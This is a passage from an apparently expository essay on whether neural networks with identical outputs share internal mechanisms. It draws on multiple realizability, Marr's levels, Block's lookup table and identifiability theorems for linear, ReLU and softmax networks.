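| Its neurons are in another order | None | Same mechanism |
| One neuron's activations are tripled, and the next layer gives them a third of the weight | The two changes cancel | Same mechanism, on most views |
| It subtracts 2 repeatedly until 0 or 1 is left | Produces the answer by other steps | Different mechanism |

Braun and colleagues count reordering and rescaling among the "simple symmetries" of neural networks. A reordered network has the same neurons and connections, numbered differently, so it resembles the case of the coloured handles. Rescaling, the only difference between the earlier networks A and C, is less clear-cut because the activations and weights it changes contribute to the output. It is a compensating difference of the kind Aizawa describes. But if rescaling produced a different mechanism, anyone could create endless new mechanisms by arithmetic alone,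 and saying that two networks work differently would mean very little. It is more useful to treat a rescaled network as the same mechanism in different units. The lobster circuits are harder to classify because their offsetting changes are spread over different cells and connections.

The two ways of telling odd from even use different intermediate results, so they are a real candidate for multiple realization. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do, may provide actual examples, since researchers have described two algorithms in them, called Clock and Pizza. Most pairs of separately trained networks do not qualify as they stand. The BERT copies, for example, behave differently on HANS, so like the ferrets, they also differ in function.

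Whether two networks share a mechanism also depends on the level of description. Two networks that both subtract may use different circuits, in which case they share an algorithm but not its implementation, a distinction the neuroscientist David Marr made in his levels of analysis. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that no single level is uniquely the mechanism, and that the right level depends on what researchers want to explain or control. A claim that two networks have the same mechanism therefore has to specify the level, or it will be open to Bechtel and Mundale's complaint about uneven descriptions.

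### Whether an explanation carries over

If two networks realize one function by different mechanisms, a researcher who has explained one will want to know how much of the explanation holds for the other. Kim (1992) raised this problem in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* with the example of jade, a name that covers two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Millions of green samples would not confirm that jade is green if they all turned out to be jadeite, because they would be no evidence about the colour of nephrite.

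Kim argues that evidence about some members of a category does not support conclusions about the rest just because the category has a name. If it did, observing that things of kind F are G would confirm that everything that is "F or H" is G, and therefore that every H is G, whatever H is. A category described with "or" can still support such inferences when the groups it joins are alike in the relevant way. For example, green emeralds from Africa support predictions about emeralds from elsewhere.

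Kim applied the point to pain. Psychologists might establish that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. That finding would give them no reason to expect the same of Martians with differently wired brains, because the pattern in humans depends on how human brains are wired. Kim concluded that if mental kinds are multiply realizable, they are not proper scientific kinds, and psychology must split into separate theories for separate physical structures.

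Ned Block objected that this leaves out what the pains of dogs and people have in common. Kim replied that they share the pattern of causes and effects that defines pain, and that functionalists can offer nothing more. Fodor's example of money is a more serious difficulty for Kim. If Gresham's law is true, evidence from coins does bear on cheques, though the two have little in common physically. The law presumably holds because of what people do with money, which is the same in both cases. So a generalization will carry over to other mechanisms if it follows from the function they share, but it may not if it depends on a particular mechanism.

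If two networks both separate odd numbers from even ones, each must carry that distinction in its final layer, so this claim holds for any network with the same behaviour. Claims about the earlier steps may not hold for all of them. Damaging the part of the last-digit network that handles a final 7 may make it fail on 7, 17 and 27 while it still classifies 8 correctly. The subtracting network has no such part, and further experiments on the last-digit network would not show how the subtracting network works.

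Kim allowed generalization within a species. Neuroscientists can learn about human brains in general by studying a few, because people are built sufficiently alike, a fact he called fortunate and contingent. Universality is the corresponding claim about neural networks, and matching outputs do not establish it.

### The missing premise

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, used formal logic to examine published arguments that infer mechanism from behaviour. Researchers often conclude that a network works as the brain does because its outputs resemble human behaviour or brain activity. The argument is that systems with the same mechanism behave alike, these two systems behave alike, and so they have the same mechanism. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Similarly, a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained,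 because someone may have washed the street.

The argument from shared behaviour to shared mechanism would be valid if only one mechanism could produce the behaviour. Multiple realizability means that more than one can, so anyone who assumes otherwise has to defend that assumption for the task at hand.

Scientists can fairly reply that they seldom claim logical proof, and that matching behaviour may still be good evidence. How good depends on how easily networks with different mechanisms would match anyway. Call that probability $q$, and assume that networks with the same mechanism always match. Bayes' rule then gives

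$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{different}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}\times\frac{1}{q}$$

If the odds of a shared mechanism are even before the test, a match raises its probability to about 95% when $q=0.05$, but only to about 53% when $q=0.9$.

A good behavioural test is therefore one on which different mechanisms would probably give different results. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for unexpected behaviour in edge cases, patterns of breakdown and other signatures of particular algorithms. HANS was such a test, because its sentences separate networks that match words from networks that use syntax. But if two networks are known to answer every possible input correctly, $q$ is 1, since any two correct mechanisms would match, and the match does not change the odds. This is true of the last-digit network and the subtracting network,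 whose answers would not reveal that they work differently, however many whole numbers were tested.

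## Marr's levels and the level at which two networks are the same

Marr's levels of analysis offer a way to say in what respect the last-digit network and the subtracting network are the same. Marr, who studied human and computer vision, argued in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982) that a full understanding of any machine that processes information covers three levels: what the machine computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the algorithm.

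### Three levels of a cash register

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. At the top level, which he called computational theory, the register performs addition. The theory also has to explain why the register adds prices rather than, say, multiplying them. Marr's answer is that shoppers expect buying nothing to cost nothing, the order of the goods not to matter, paying for two piles separately to cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item to cancel its price. He says these conditions define addition. They rule out multiplication, but the algebraic rules behind them also hold for addition on a clock face.

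At the middle level, the cash register needs a representation and an algorithm. Marr uses "representation" to mean a scheme for encoding information, such as a number system, and not a matrix of recorded activations. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each scheme makes some facts easy to read off and others hard to see, so the choice of scheme affects which algorithms work. For example, the last digit shows whether a number is odd or even in decimal and in binary, but not in base three, where 3 and 6 both end in 0. Most cash registers use decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9.

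The bottom level is the hardware. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the register, with a brain and a pencil in place of wires and transistors. Marr also mentions a computer that was built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, and plays noughts and crosses using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

"The same" therefore means something different at each level. A binary register and a decimal one both add, but they encode numbers differently. The child and the decimal register may share an algorithm but not hardware. Because of multiple realizability, two systems can be the same at one level and differ at the levels below it. Two registers that match in every physical detail must also run the same algorithm and give the same totals, but people often mean less than a full physical match by "the same hardware". Two laptops of the same model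 can run different programs, and two networks with the same architecture can have different weights.

Two systems can also share a goal, and so be the same at the top level, without being behaviourally equivalent. Marr and Tomaso Poggio developed two algorithms for stereo vision, which recovers depth by matching the images from the two eyes. Both algorithms had the same computational theory, but experiments on human perception counted against the first and favoured the second. The experiments could separate them only because the algorithms behaved differently in some conditions. Marr wrote that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they reach their limits or lack critical information. Similarly, all 100 BERT copies had the same task but gave different answers on HANS.

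### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction, between procedures that only give the same outputs and procedures that also work in the same way. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, explains it with an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It could be following either of these rules:

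$$T_1:\ (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)+n$$

$$T_2:\ (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)+(2n-n)$$

The rules $T_1$ and $T_2$ are weakly equivalent because they give the same output for every input, such as 727 for 7. Strong equivalence also requires their intermediate states to correspond. Each state $S$ that a system passes through under one rule must have exactly one counterpart, $f(S)$, under the other. If the first rule takes the system from $S_1$ to $S_2$, the second must take it from $f(S_1)$ to $f(S_2)$. $T_1$ and $T_2$ are not strongly equivalent, because $T_2$ doubles $n$ and then subtracts $n$. Flanagan was willing to accept both rules as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they describe incompatible processes inside the computer, so at most one can be true.

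Taken literally, Buller's definition is too easy to satisfy. One procedure might quadruple a number by doubling it twice, while another triples it and adds the original number. Each has one intermediate result, and pairing $2n$ with $3n$ meets both conditions, although the steps are different. Networks with the same number of layers raise the same problem, because one can pair their activations input by input almost regardless of what they compute. A useful definition has to restrict which pairings count.

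Every algorithm presupposes a set of basic operations, which Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, calls the functional architecture. He holds that a model can be strongly equivalent to a mental process only if researchers have independent grounds for thinking that the mind has the basic operations the model uses. If an operation involves further mental steps, it isn't basic, and the model leaves those steps unexplained.

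Pylyshyn therefore looked for evidence of hidden steps. Researchers could record people's eye movements or ask them to think aloud while they solved a problem, though he warned that people miss steps and invent reasons afterwards. Errors can also provide evidence. Researchers found that they could explain many of children's seemingly careless subtraction mistakes by assuming that the children were following detailed rules. Pylyshyn also proposed that a basic operation should not change with a person's goals and beliefs, since such a change would itself need a psychological explanation.

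Response times were the most widely used evidence. In a 1966 experiment that Buller describes, Saul Sternberg showed people lists of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds, waited two seconds and asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. People took longer when the list was longer, but the position of the digit made no difference. This suggests that they searched the whole list even when the digit was near the start. A search that stopped at the digit would give the same answers, so the two procedures are weakly equivalent and can be distinguished only by their timing.

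The inference from timing is less secure than it looks. Dawson (2022), in *Cognitive Architectures*, uses Sternberg's experiments to illustrate that researchers can infer different processes from the same results. For example, people might check all the digits at once, but more slowly when there are more of them. Buller objects more generally that a theory of mental steps predicts how many steps a problem takes, whereas an experiment measures seconds, and a short procedure can be slow if its steps are slow. He argues that step counts and times can be compared only if each type of step always corresponds to the same type of brain process, which defenders of multiple realizability deny.

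The evidence available about neural networks is nearly the opposite. An ordinary image classifier performs the same number of operations on every image, so its response time reveals almost nothing about its algorithm. But anyone who has the weights can inspect all of its intermediate states, whereas psychologists could only infer those of their subjects. Researchers lack a way to know which of these states matter and what they encode.

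### Block's lookup table

Weak equivalence can hold between systems that have almost nothing in common inside. In the best-known example, from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a machine holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one party's contributions make sense. Block suggests they could base that party on a particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it repeats the process with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and continues in this way.

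Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine has that capacity, but he concluded that it has no intelligence, because programmers thought of all its clever remarks in advance. Philosophers still dispute that conclusion, but the comparison of networks needs only a less controversial point. If the programmers recorded exactly what Aunt Bertha would say, she and the machine would give the same answers in any hour-long conversation, yet nobody would claim that the same mechanism produced them.

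The main reply is that no such machine could exist. Block himself considers an estimate of $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences, a figure he calls arbitrary, with 100 of them in an hour's conversation. The list would then need $(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated how long a conversation such a machine could physically sustain, given the time needed to move information around. In a short summary of the paper, *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), he puts the limit at a few seconds and says the calculation assumes only the laws of physics.

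Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is a fair reply when the target is a definition of intelligence, because one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. But universality is a claim about the networks that training actually produces, and a machine that nobody could build gives no reason to expect different mechanisms in those networks.

Whether the physical limit rules out a lookup table depends on the number of possible inputs. A complete table for classifying the whole numbers from 0 to 99 as odd or even has 100 entries, which a small network could easily store. A complete table for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels would need more entries than any computer could hold. But a table that covers only a test set is always feasible, because someone has already collected every input in it. The limit therefore helps when the claim is that two networks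 agree on all possible images, but not when they have only been observed to agree on 10,000.

Even if giant tables are excluded, many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Block imagines one computer that predicts a person's typing by calculating the movements of all the particles in the person's body, and another that does so by simulating every neuron. These computers work differently, and neither has to store every conversation.

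Some defenders of the behavioural view might also require the machine to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that they would then be conceding his point, because the new requirement concerns internal processing. Similarly, someone who argues that two networks have too few weights to be lookup tables may well be right, but is no longer relying on outputs alone.

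### From cash registers to trained networks

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply Marr's levels to a trained language model that handles grammar well. The claim at the computational level is that the model can complete sentences grammatically. An algorithmic claim might be that the model finds the subject, works out whether that subject is singular or plural, and chooses the matching verb form. An implementation claim would identify the neurons that encode singular and plural. Two models could be the same at the first two levels but use quite different neurons.

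He and colleagues think that interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. In their example, before researchers look for the circuits behind deception, they need to say what would count as lying for an AI system and when a model could lie at all. Comparing two models also requires such a definition, because the claim that both contain a "deception circuit" is meaningless until someone has defined the behaviour.

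Other researchers apply the levels to training. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, discuss Jessica Hamrick and Shakir Mohamed's analysis of reinforcement learning. In that analysis, the computational level is the task of choosing the actions that earn the most reward, the algorithm is the learning algorithm, and the implementation includes the architecture and training settings. This may help engineers think about design choices, but it cannot settle anything about universality, because two networks that differ only in their seeds match at all three levels by construction, whatever each has learned.

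Even when the subject is the trained network itself, researchers disagree about what to call its algorithm. One candidate is the forward pass, the sequence of calculations that turns an input into an output, which the code specifies completely. Davies and Khakzar regard this as a trivial use of Marr's levels because it leaves out what the activations encode and what the calculations accomplish. They want both interpreted before anyone speaks of the network's representations or algorithm.

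The case for their view is stronger when there are two networks to compare. If the algorithm is the forward pass with all its weights, then nearly any two training runs produce different algorithms, even the rescaled networks A and C count as different, and universality is false almost by definition. If it is the forward pass without the weights, then all networks with the same architecture run the same algorithm, even if one recognizes dogs and another recognizes tumours, and universality is true almost by definition. Experiments can test universality only if the algorithm is described at a level somewhere in between.

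Nobody has a general method for finding that description. Pylyshyn discusses the same difficulty in psychology, drawing on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on problem solving. If a theorist's basic steps are too large, they leave the important processing inside them unexplained, and if they are too small, individual steps look arbitrary because the reason for them lies in a larger plan. "The network works out the plural" may be too large a step, and a single multiplication is almost certainly too small. Pylyshyn's requirement of fixed basic operations doesn't obviously help. The operations that stay fixed across networks with the same architecture are the multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions of the forward pass, which is the description Davies and Khakzar find trivial.

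It is also unclear how well the levels separate in a system that no one designed. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, proposed four "nearly independent" levels, including one between the algorithm and the hardware for committing the algorithm to particular mechanisms. His later version has three, "coupled, but only loosely". Loosely coupled levels are a natural way to describe a cash register, because engineers can decide that it should add, then choose a method, then choose the parts. Training instead adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce errors, and no one chooses an algorithm.

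He and colleagues accept that the levels constrain one another and see this as useful, because knowing the task narrows the search for algorithms and knowing the network's components rules out algorithms they could not run. Williams and colleagues give more reason for caution. They describe mechanisms as nested, so that a single step at one level is a whole mechanism at the next level down. The firing of a neuron, for example, depends on the opening and closing of ion channels. They also suggest that a model's output often results from many small, interacting routines that have proved useful across tasks. Such a network may have no tidy algorithm for another network to share, although the two could still share some routines.

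The levels can still be useful despite these doubts, but they are better treated as questions to ask about a network than as layers inside it. Stating the level of a claim can also show that two researchers do not really disagree. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks follow different algorithms under one description, while other researchers have argued that a more abstract description covers both.

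### Universality claims by level

Researchers often make claims about universality without stating which of Marr's levels they mean, and some of these claims are hard to assign to a level. He et al. place the study of circuits at the implementation level, whereas Davies and Khakzar treat discovering circuits as a way to interpret algorithms. Both can be right, depending on how a circuit is described. "These eight neurons, with these connections" is a claim about implementation, while "a part that detects windows feeds a part that detects cars" is closer to a claim about an algorithm.

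Similarity scores such as CKA give only indirect evidence about representation, because networks with different features can also score highly. The table sorts five common claims by the level they concern and lists some differences that each claim still allows.

| Claim about two networks | Level | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs, on stated inputs | Computational, but only what they compute and not why | All the steps in between, and the outputs on other inputs |
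| Same abstract algorithm | Algorithm | The neurons and connections that carry it out |
| Same features | Representation | How later layers combine the features |
| Same similarity structure | Representation, indirectly | The features behind the similarities, and the outputs |
| Same circuit | Implementation or algorithm, depending on how finely one describes the circuit | Exact weights, and everything outside the circuit |

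## How much equal outputs fix inside a network

For some networks, researchers can prove which internal differences are compatible with equal outputs. In a purely linear network, equal outputs place almost no constraint on the hidden layer, but in some nonlinear networks they determine every weight, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons.

### Changing the inside of a linear network

Consider a network with two layers and no nonlinear step. It multiplies an input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by a second matrix $W_2$ to get the output:

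$$y = W_2W_1x$$

Now take any invertible matrix $Q$ with one row and one column per hidden neuron. Replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$, and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The two changes cancel:

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x = W_2W_1x$$

The output stays the same for every input, but the hidden activations change from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$. Reordering the neurons, rescaling them and rotating the activations are all special cases of this change.

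Suppose that $W_1$ and $W_2$ are both the identity matrix, so the network simply copies its input. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have hidden activations at right angles to each other, with a cosine similarity of 0. Now apply

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden activations for the first input are still (1, 0), but those for the second become (1, 1). The cosine between the two vectors rises to $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. The new second layer turns (1, 1) back into (0, 1), so the outputs don't change.

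Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is unaffected by this change. It finds the combinations of neurons in each network that correlate best, so its score stays at 1 for any invertible $Q$. Linear regression also still predicts one hidden layer perfectly from the other. CKA is unchanged by rotations but not by this $Q$. If we add the inputs (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the CKA between the two networks is $12/\sqrt{224}$, or about 0.80. With only two inputs it would be 1, because after centring any two distinct points have the same similarity structure up to scale. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between inputs in one network with those in the other, is also affected by the change.

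### Four families of solutions

Braun and colleagues worked out every setting of the weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible squared error on its training data. They assume that the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as the smaller of the input and output layers, but they assume nothing about the structure of the data or the training method. They then single out four families of solutions according to what else, if anything, the weights minimize. In the table, "size" means the sum of squared entries.

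| Family | What it minimizes besides training error | Where outputs must match | Similarities between training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Training inputs | Nearly free |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map $W_2W_1$ | All inputs | Nearly free |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of $W_2$ | Training inputs | Fixed |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of $W_1$ plus size of $W_2$ | All inputs | Fixed |

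Agreement on more inputs does not make the representations more alike. Two least-squares networks compute the same function everywhere, but they can differ considerably in which inputs they represent as similar. Two networks with minimum representation norm may disagree on inputs that are not combinations of the training inputs, yet they represent the training inputs with identical similarities.

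Hidden representations in the general and least-squares families can vary partly because of $Q$ and partly because the hidden layer can carry details of the input that the task does not need, as long as the readout cancels them. The two minimum-norm families exclude both sources of variation except for rotations and reflections, which do not change the similarities.

Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items arranged in a hierarchy to show how much a network's hidden activations can vary without the minimum-norm constraints. The network had to give each item's categories. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. The inputs were random vectors, so they contained no information about the hierarchy. In the solution with minimum representation norm, items that were close in the hierarchy had similar hidden activations. They also found a least-squares solution that solved the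 task just as well but whose hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant.

They then examined how this freedom affects two methods that neuroscientists use to compare networks with brains. They moved simulated networks at random through the least-squares family and the two minimum-norm families, and compared the hidden layers of pairs of networks along the way, some solving the same task and some different tasks.

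With linear regression, pairs that solved the same task scored only slightly higher on average than pairs that solved different tasks, and the score depended more on each network's family. Least-squares networks predicted other networks' activations well, even across tasks, because their hidden layers retained more of the input. Minimum-norm networks predicted least-squares networks poorly, even on the same task, because they had discarded information irrelevant to the task. A high regression score may therefore show only that the predicting network's hidden layer retains a lot of information about the input.

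Representational similarity analysis (RSA) scores involving a least-squares network fluctuated unpredictably as its weights changed, even though its outputs stayed the same. Scores between minimum-norm networks were stable, but a network with minimum representation norm and one with minimum weight norm did not match perfectly even when they solved the same task. RSA therefore reliably indicates shared function only if something other than the outputs fixes the similarity structure.

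### Noise in the weights

Braun and colleagues asked what might favour the fixed, task-specific representations. Good performance on new data cannot favour them, because the error on any data set depends only on the outputs, and therefore on the product $W_2W_1$, which $Q$ leaves unchanged.

Robustness to input noise has the same limitation. Independent zero-mean noise adds an expected error proportional to the size of $W_2W_1$. This favours least-squares solutions over other general solutions, but the representations in least-squares solutions are still nearly unconstrained.

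Noise in the weights is different because it disturbs each layer separately. Take a network with one neuron per layer that has to copy its input, so that $w_1w_2=1$. If random errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ disturb the weights, the network multiplies its input by

$$(w_1+e_1)(w_2+e_2)=1+w_1e_2+w_2e_1+e_1e_2$$

A network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$ computes the same function when both weights are 1 as when they are 10 and 0.1, but noise in the weights affects the two versions differently. If the errors in the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the expected squared error in the output for an input of 1 is $s^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)+s^4$. With $s=0.1$, this is about 0.02 when both weights are 1 and about 1 when they are 10 and 0.1, because the large first weight amplifies the noise in the second.

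The same reasoning applies to the earlier example with four weights in each layer. The squared weights add up to 4 in the original network and to 6 after the change by $Q$, so a little noise in the weights causes about 50% more error. Rotations and reflections keep the total at 4, the minimum. In every network that reaches this minimum, the cosine between the representations of the two inputs is 0.

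Braun and colleagues prove more generally that if the weight noise is independent, has mean zero and is scaled to the size of the inputs and the number of outputs, the solutions with minimum representation norm are the only ones with the lowest expected error. They suggest that brains and artificial networks may develop similar representations because both benefit from tolerating noisy parameters. Their analysis leaves open the empirical question of whether ordinary training favours such solutions. Two networks with identical outputs can differ in their robustness to weight noise, so it has to be measured by disturbing the weights rather than by comparing the networks' outputs.

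### Elephants in a nonlinear network

Most networks have a nonlinear step between layers, which rules out most choices of $Q$. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, ReLU turns the hidden values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first apply the earlier $Q$, the values become (0, −1), and ReLU turns them into (0, 0), which $Q^{-1}$ cannot turn back into (1, 0).

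Nonlinear networks still have some freedom in their hidden activations. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then altered the network so that its hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, requiring only that the predicted digit stay the same for every training image. This is less striking than the linear elephant, because the altered network could give different scores from the original, or different answers on new images.

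Some changes do preserve a ReLU network's output for every input:

- rescaling a neuron by a positive factor that the next layer cancels, as in the earlier networks A and C;
- adding a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights;
- duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

Braun and colleagues used exact changes of this kind to make the similarity structure depend on arbitrary choices of weights. Noise in the weights again distinguished the versions. Networks with rescaled or added neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals. Those with duplicated neurons lost less accuracy than the other altered versions because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

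The altered networks have different representations, but not necessarily different mechanisms. A neuron with zero outgoing weights has no effect on the output, so it can change a network's representation without changing the mechanism that produces the output. Some differences in representation are therefore compatible with the claim that the networks share a mechanism, but they make similarity scores an unreliable test of that claim.

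### When the function determines the weights

ReLU also makes it possible to infer weights from outputs. As the input moves, the output of a ReLU network changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, and then the rate changes abruptly. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, call the inputs where this happens folds.

In a network with two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line, which creates a fold in the network's function. The line's position gives the neuron's incoming weights up to scale. A second-layer neuron's fold can bend where it crosses a first-layer fold. If the folds cross often enough, we can identify the first-layer folds, recover that layer's weights, and repeat the process for the next layer. If they rarely cross, a straight fold could come from either layer, and we can't tell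 which from the function alone.

Phuong and Lampert therefore construct a network whose folds cross enough. Their theorem covers architectures with a single output, at least two neurons in every hidden layer, and no layer wider than the one before. In each such architecture, at least one network has the same weights, up to reordering and positive rescaling, as any other "general" network that gives the same outputs throughout a bounded, open region of inputs. Almost all networks are general. The condition excludes degenerate cases, such as neurons that exactly cancel each other.

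The theorem shows that no other rule for changing weights can preserve the function of every network with such an architecture, because the rule would also have to work on the constructed network. It does not show that every network's function determines its weights, since particular networks can have extra freedom, which *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) calls hidden symmetries. For example, if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes $\max(0,x-2)$ always outputs 0, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's function.

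*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) proves a theorem about any two networks with the same number of layers and the same number of neurons in each layer. If both networks meet certain technical conditions on how they divide up their inputs, and their outputs match throughout a suitable domain, then their weights are the same up to reordering and positive rescaling. Researchers are still working out which conditions are enough. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) cites a recent example showing that two candidate conditions are not sufficient.

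Where such a theorem applies, it supplies the premise that Guest and Martin found missing from arguments that infer mechanism from behaviour. Only one mechanism of that architecture could have produced the outputs, if reordering and rescaling do not count as differences. But the theorems require exact agreement throughout a continuous region, which no finite test can establish. They do not apply to networks that receive only whole numbers, such as the last-digit and subtracting networks, because whole numbers do not form a continuous region. They also require equal architecture, which excludes networks with added or duplicated neurons.

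Even when the function determines the weights in this sense, the rescaling that remains possible can change the CKA score.

### The last hidden layer

A different group of theorems concerns the representation just before the readout. They do not require ReLU, or any other particular kind of layer below it. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks that assign probabilities to answers by the rule

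$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, called the embedding, and $g(y)$ is the list of readout weights for answer $y$, called the unembedding. Many image classifiers and language models have this form, including GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

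$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)$$

Suppose a second network, with embedding $f'$ and unembedding $g'$, produces the same probabilities. Then the right-hand sides must be equal too. If both networks have $M$ neurons in the last hidden layer, $M$ suitable pairs of answers give $M$ equations. Put the unembedding differences into the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$. The equations become $L'^{\mathsf T}f'(x)=L^{\mathsf T}f(x)$, and solving them gives

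$$f'(x)=Af(x),\qquad A=(L'^{\mathsf T})^{-1}L^{\mathsf T}$$

The embeddings are therefore the same up to one invertible linear map, $A$. The linear network had the same freedom, represented there by $Q$. If both networks satisfy the assumptions, CCA between their last hidden layers is 1, but CKA can be lower.

The main assumption is diversity, which ensures that $L$ and $L'$ are invertible. It requires at least $M+1$ possible answers, with unembeddings that differ in enough independent directions. Language models can easily meet this condition. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens but only hundreds or thousands of neurons in its last hidden layer. The digit classifier with the elephants falls far short, with only ten answers for 1,024 hidden neurons.

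The derivation works one input at a time, so if two networks meet the diversity condition and give exactly equal probabilities on a finite test set, their embeddings of those test inputs are linearly related. Agreeing only on the top answer would not be enough, because the equations use the full probabilities.

Real networks do not match exactly, so Roeder and colleagues tested how close they come. In a simulation designed to meet the assumptions, with 18 classes and a two-neuron representation, the CCA between two separately trained networks rose almost to its maximum. In networks trained on image patches, it rose with the amount of data and the size of the network. Across four released versions of GPT-2, compared on about 2,000 sentences, the last hidden layers were much more strongly correlated than three earlier layers.

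The GPT-2 result fits the theory but does not test it directly, because the theorem assumes that the networks give equal probabilities and have the same number of neurons in their last hidden layers. The four GPT-2 versions have different sizes and give different probabilities.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the assumptions of equal size and diversity. Equal probabilities then fix only the parts of the embedding and unembedding that affect the logit differences. Suppose the embeddings fill three dimensions but the unembedding differences all lie in a plane. The part of the embedding perpendicular to that plane never affects the probabilities, so it can vary in any way. The parts that do affect the probabilities are still the same up to an invertible linear map.

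Researchers often find that differences in meaning correspond to directions in a language model's representations. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may run parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, such a linear property holds either in every model with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. Another of their examples is a linear boundary between texts for which the most likely answer to "Is the text written in English?" is "yes" and those for which it is "no". Under these conditions, some findings about one model's representations therefore also apply to any other model with the same outputs.

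### Nearly equal is not enough

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' output probabilities does not guarantee that their embeddings are nearly linearly related. Fehlauer and colleagues used KL divergence to compare language models.

A made-up example shows why. Two classifiers look at a photograph of a cat:

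| Answer | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9980 | 0.9980 |
| Dog | 0.0019 | 0.0001 |
| Truck | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |

The KL divergence between the two classifiers' outputs is only about 0.005, because it gives very little weight to unlikely answers. But the first classifier assigns "dog" 19 times the probability of "truck", and the second does the reverse. The linear identifiability proof relies on such ratios, so the two embeddings need not be close to linearly related.

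Nielsen and colleagues build pairs of models on this principle. In the first model, each answer's unembedding points in a different direction, and each input's embedding is closest to the unembedding of its answer. The second model arranges the answers in a different order, so answers that were neighbours in the first can be far apart. Lengthening all the unembeddings makes both models more confident and brings their probabilities closer together without changing their embeddings. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean CCA stayed at about 0.001. The construction, which needs at least one more answer than there are neurons in the last hidden layer, shows that two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have very different representations.

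Something similar happened in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Nielsen and colleagues gave the networks a last hidden layer of just two neurons so that they could plot the embeddings. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one network, but between the cars and the horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA of only 0.55.

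This is good evidence that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations. However, the two networks' probabilities were not nearly equal, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, higher than in any of the simulated pairs. The two-neuron layer is also much narrower than usual.

Nielsen and colleagues propose another measure of closeness, which compares log-probabilities and so gives unlikely answers much more weight. If two models are within $\epsilon$ of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. The proof assumes a stronger form of diversity and conditions that exclude constant or redundant log-probabilities.

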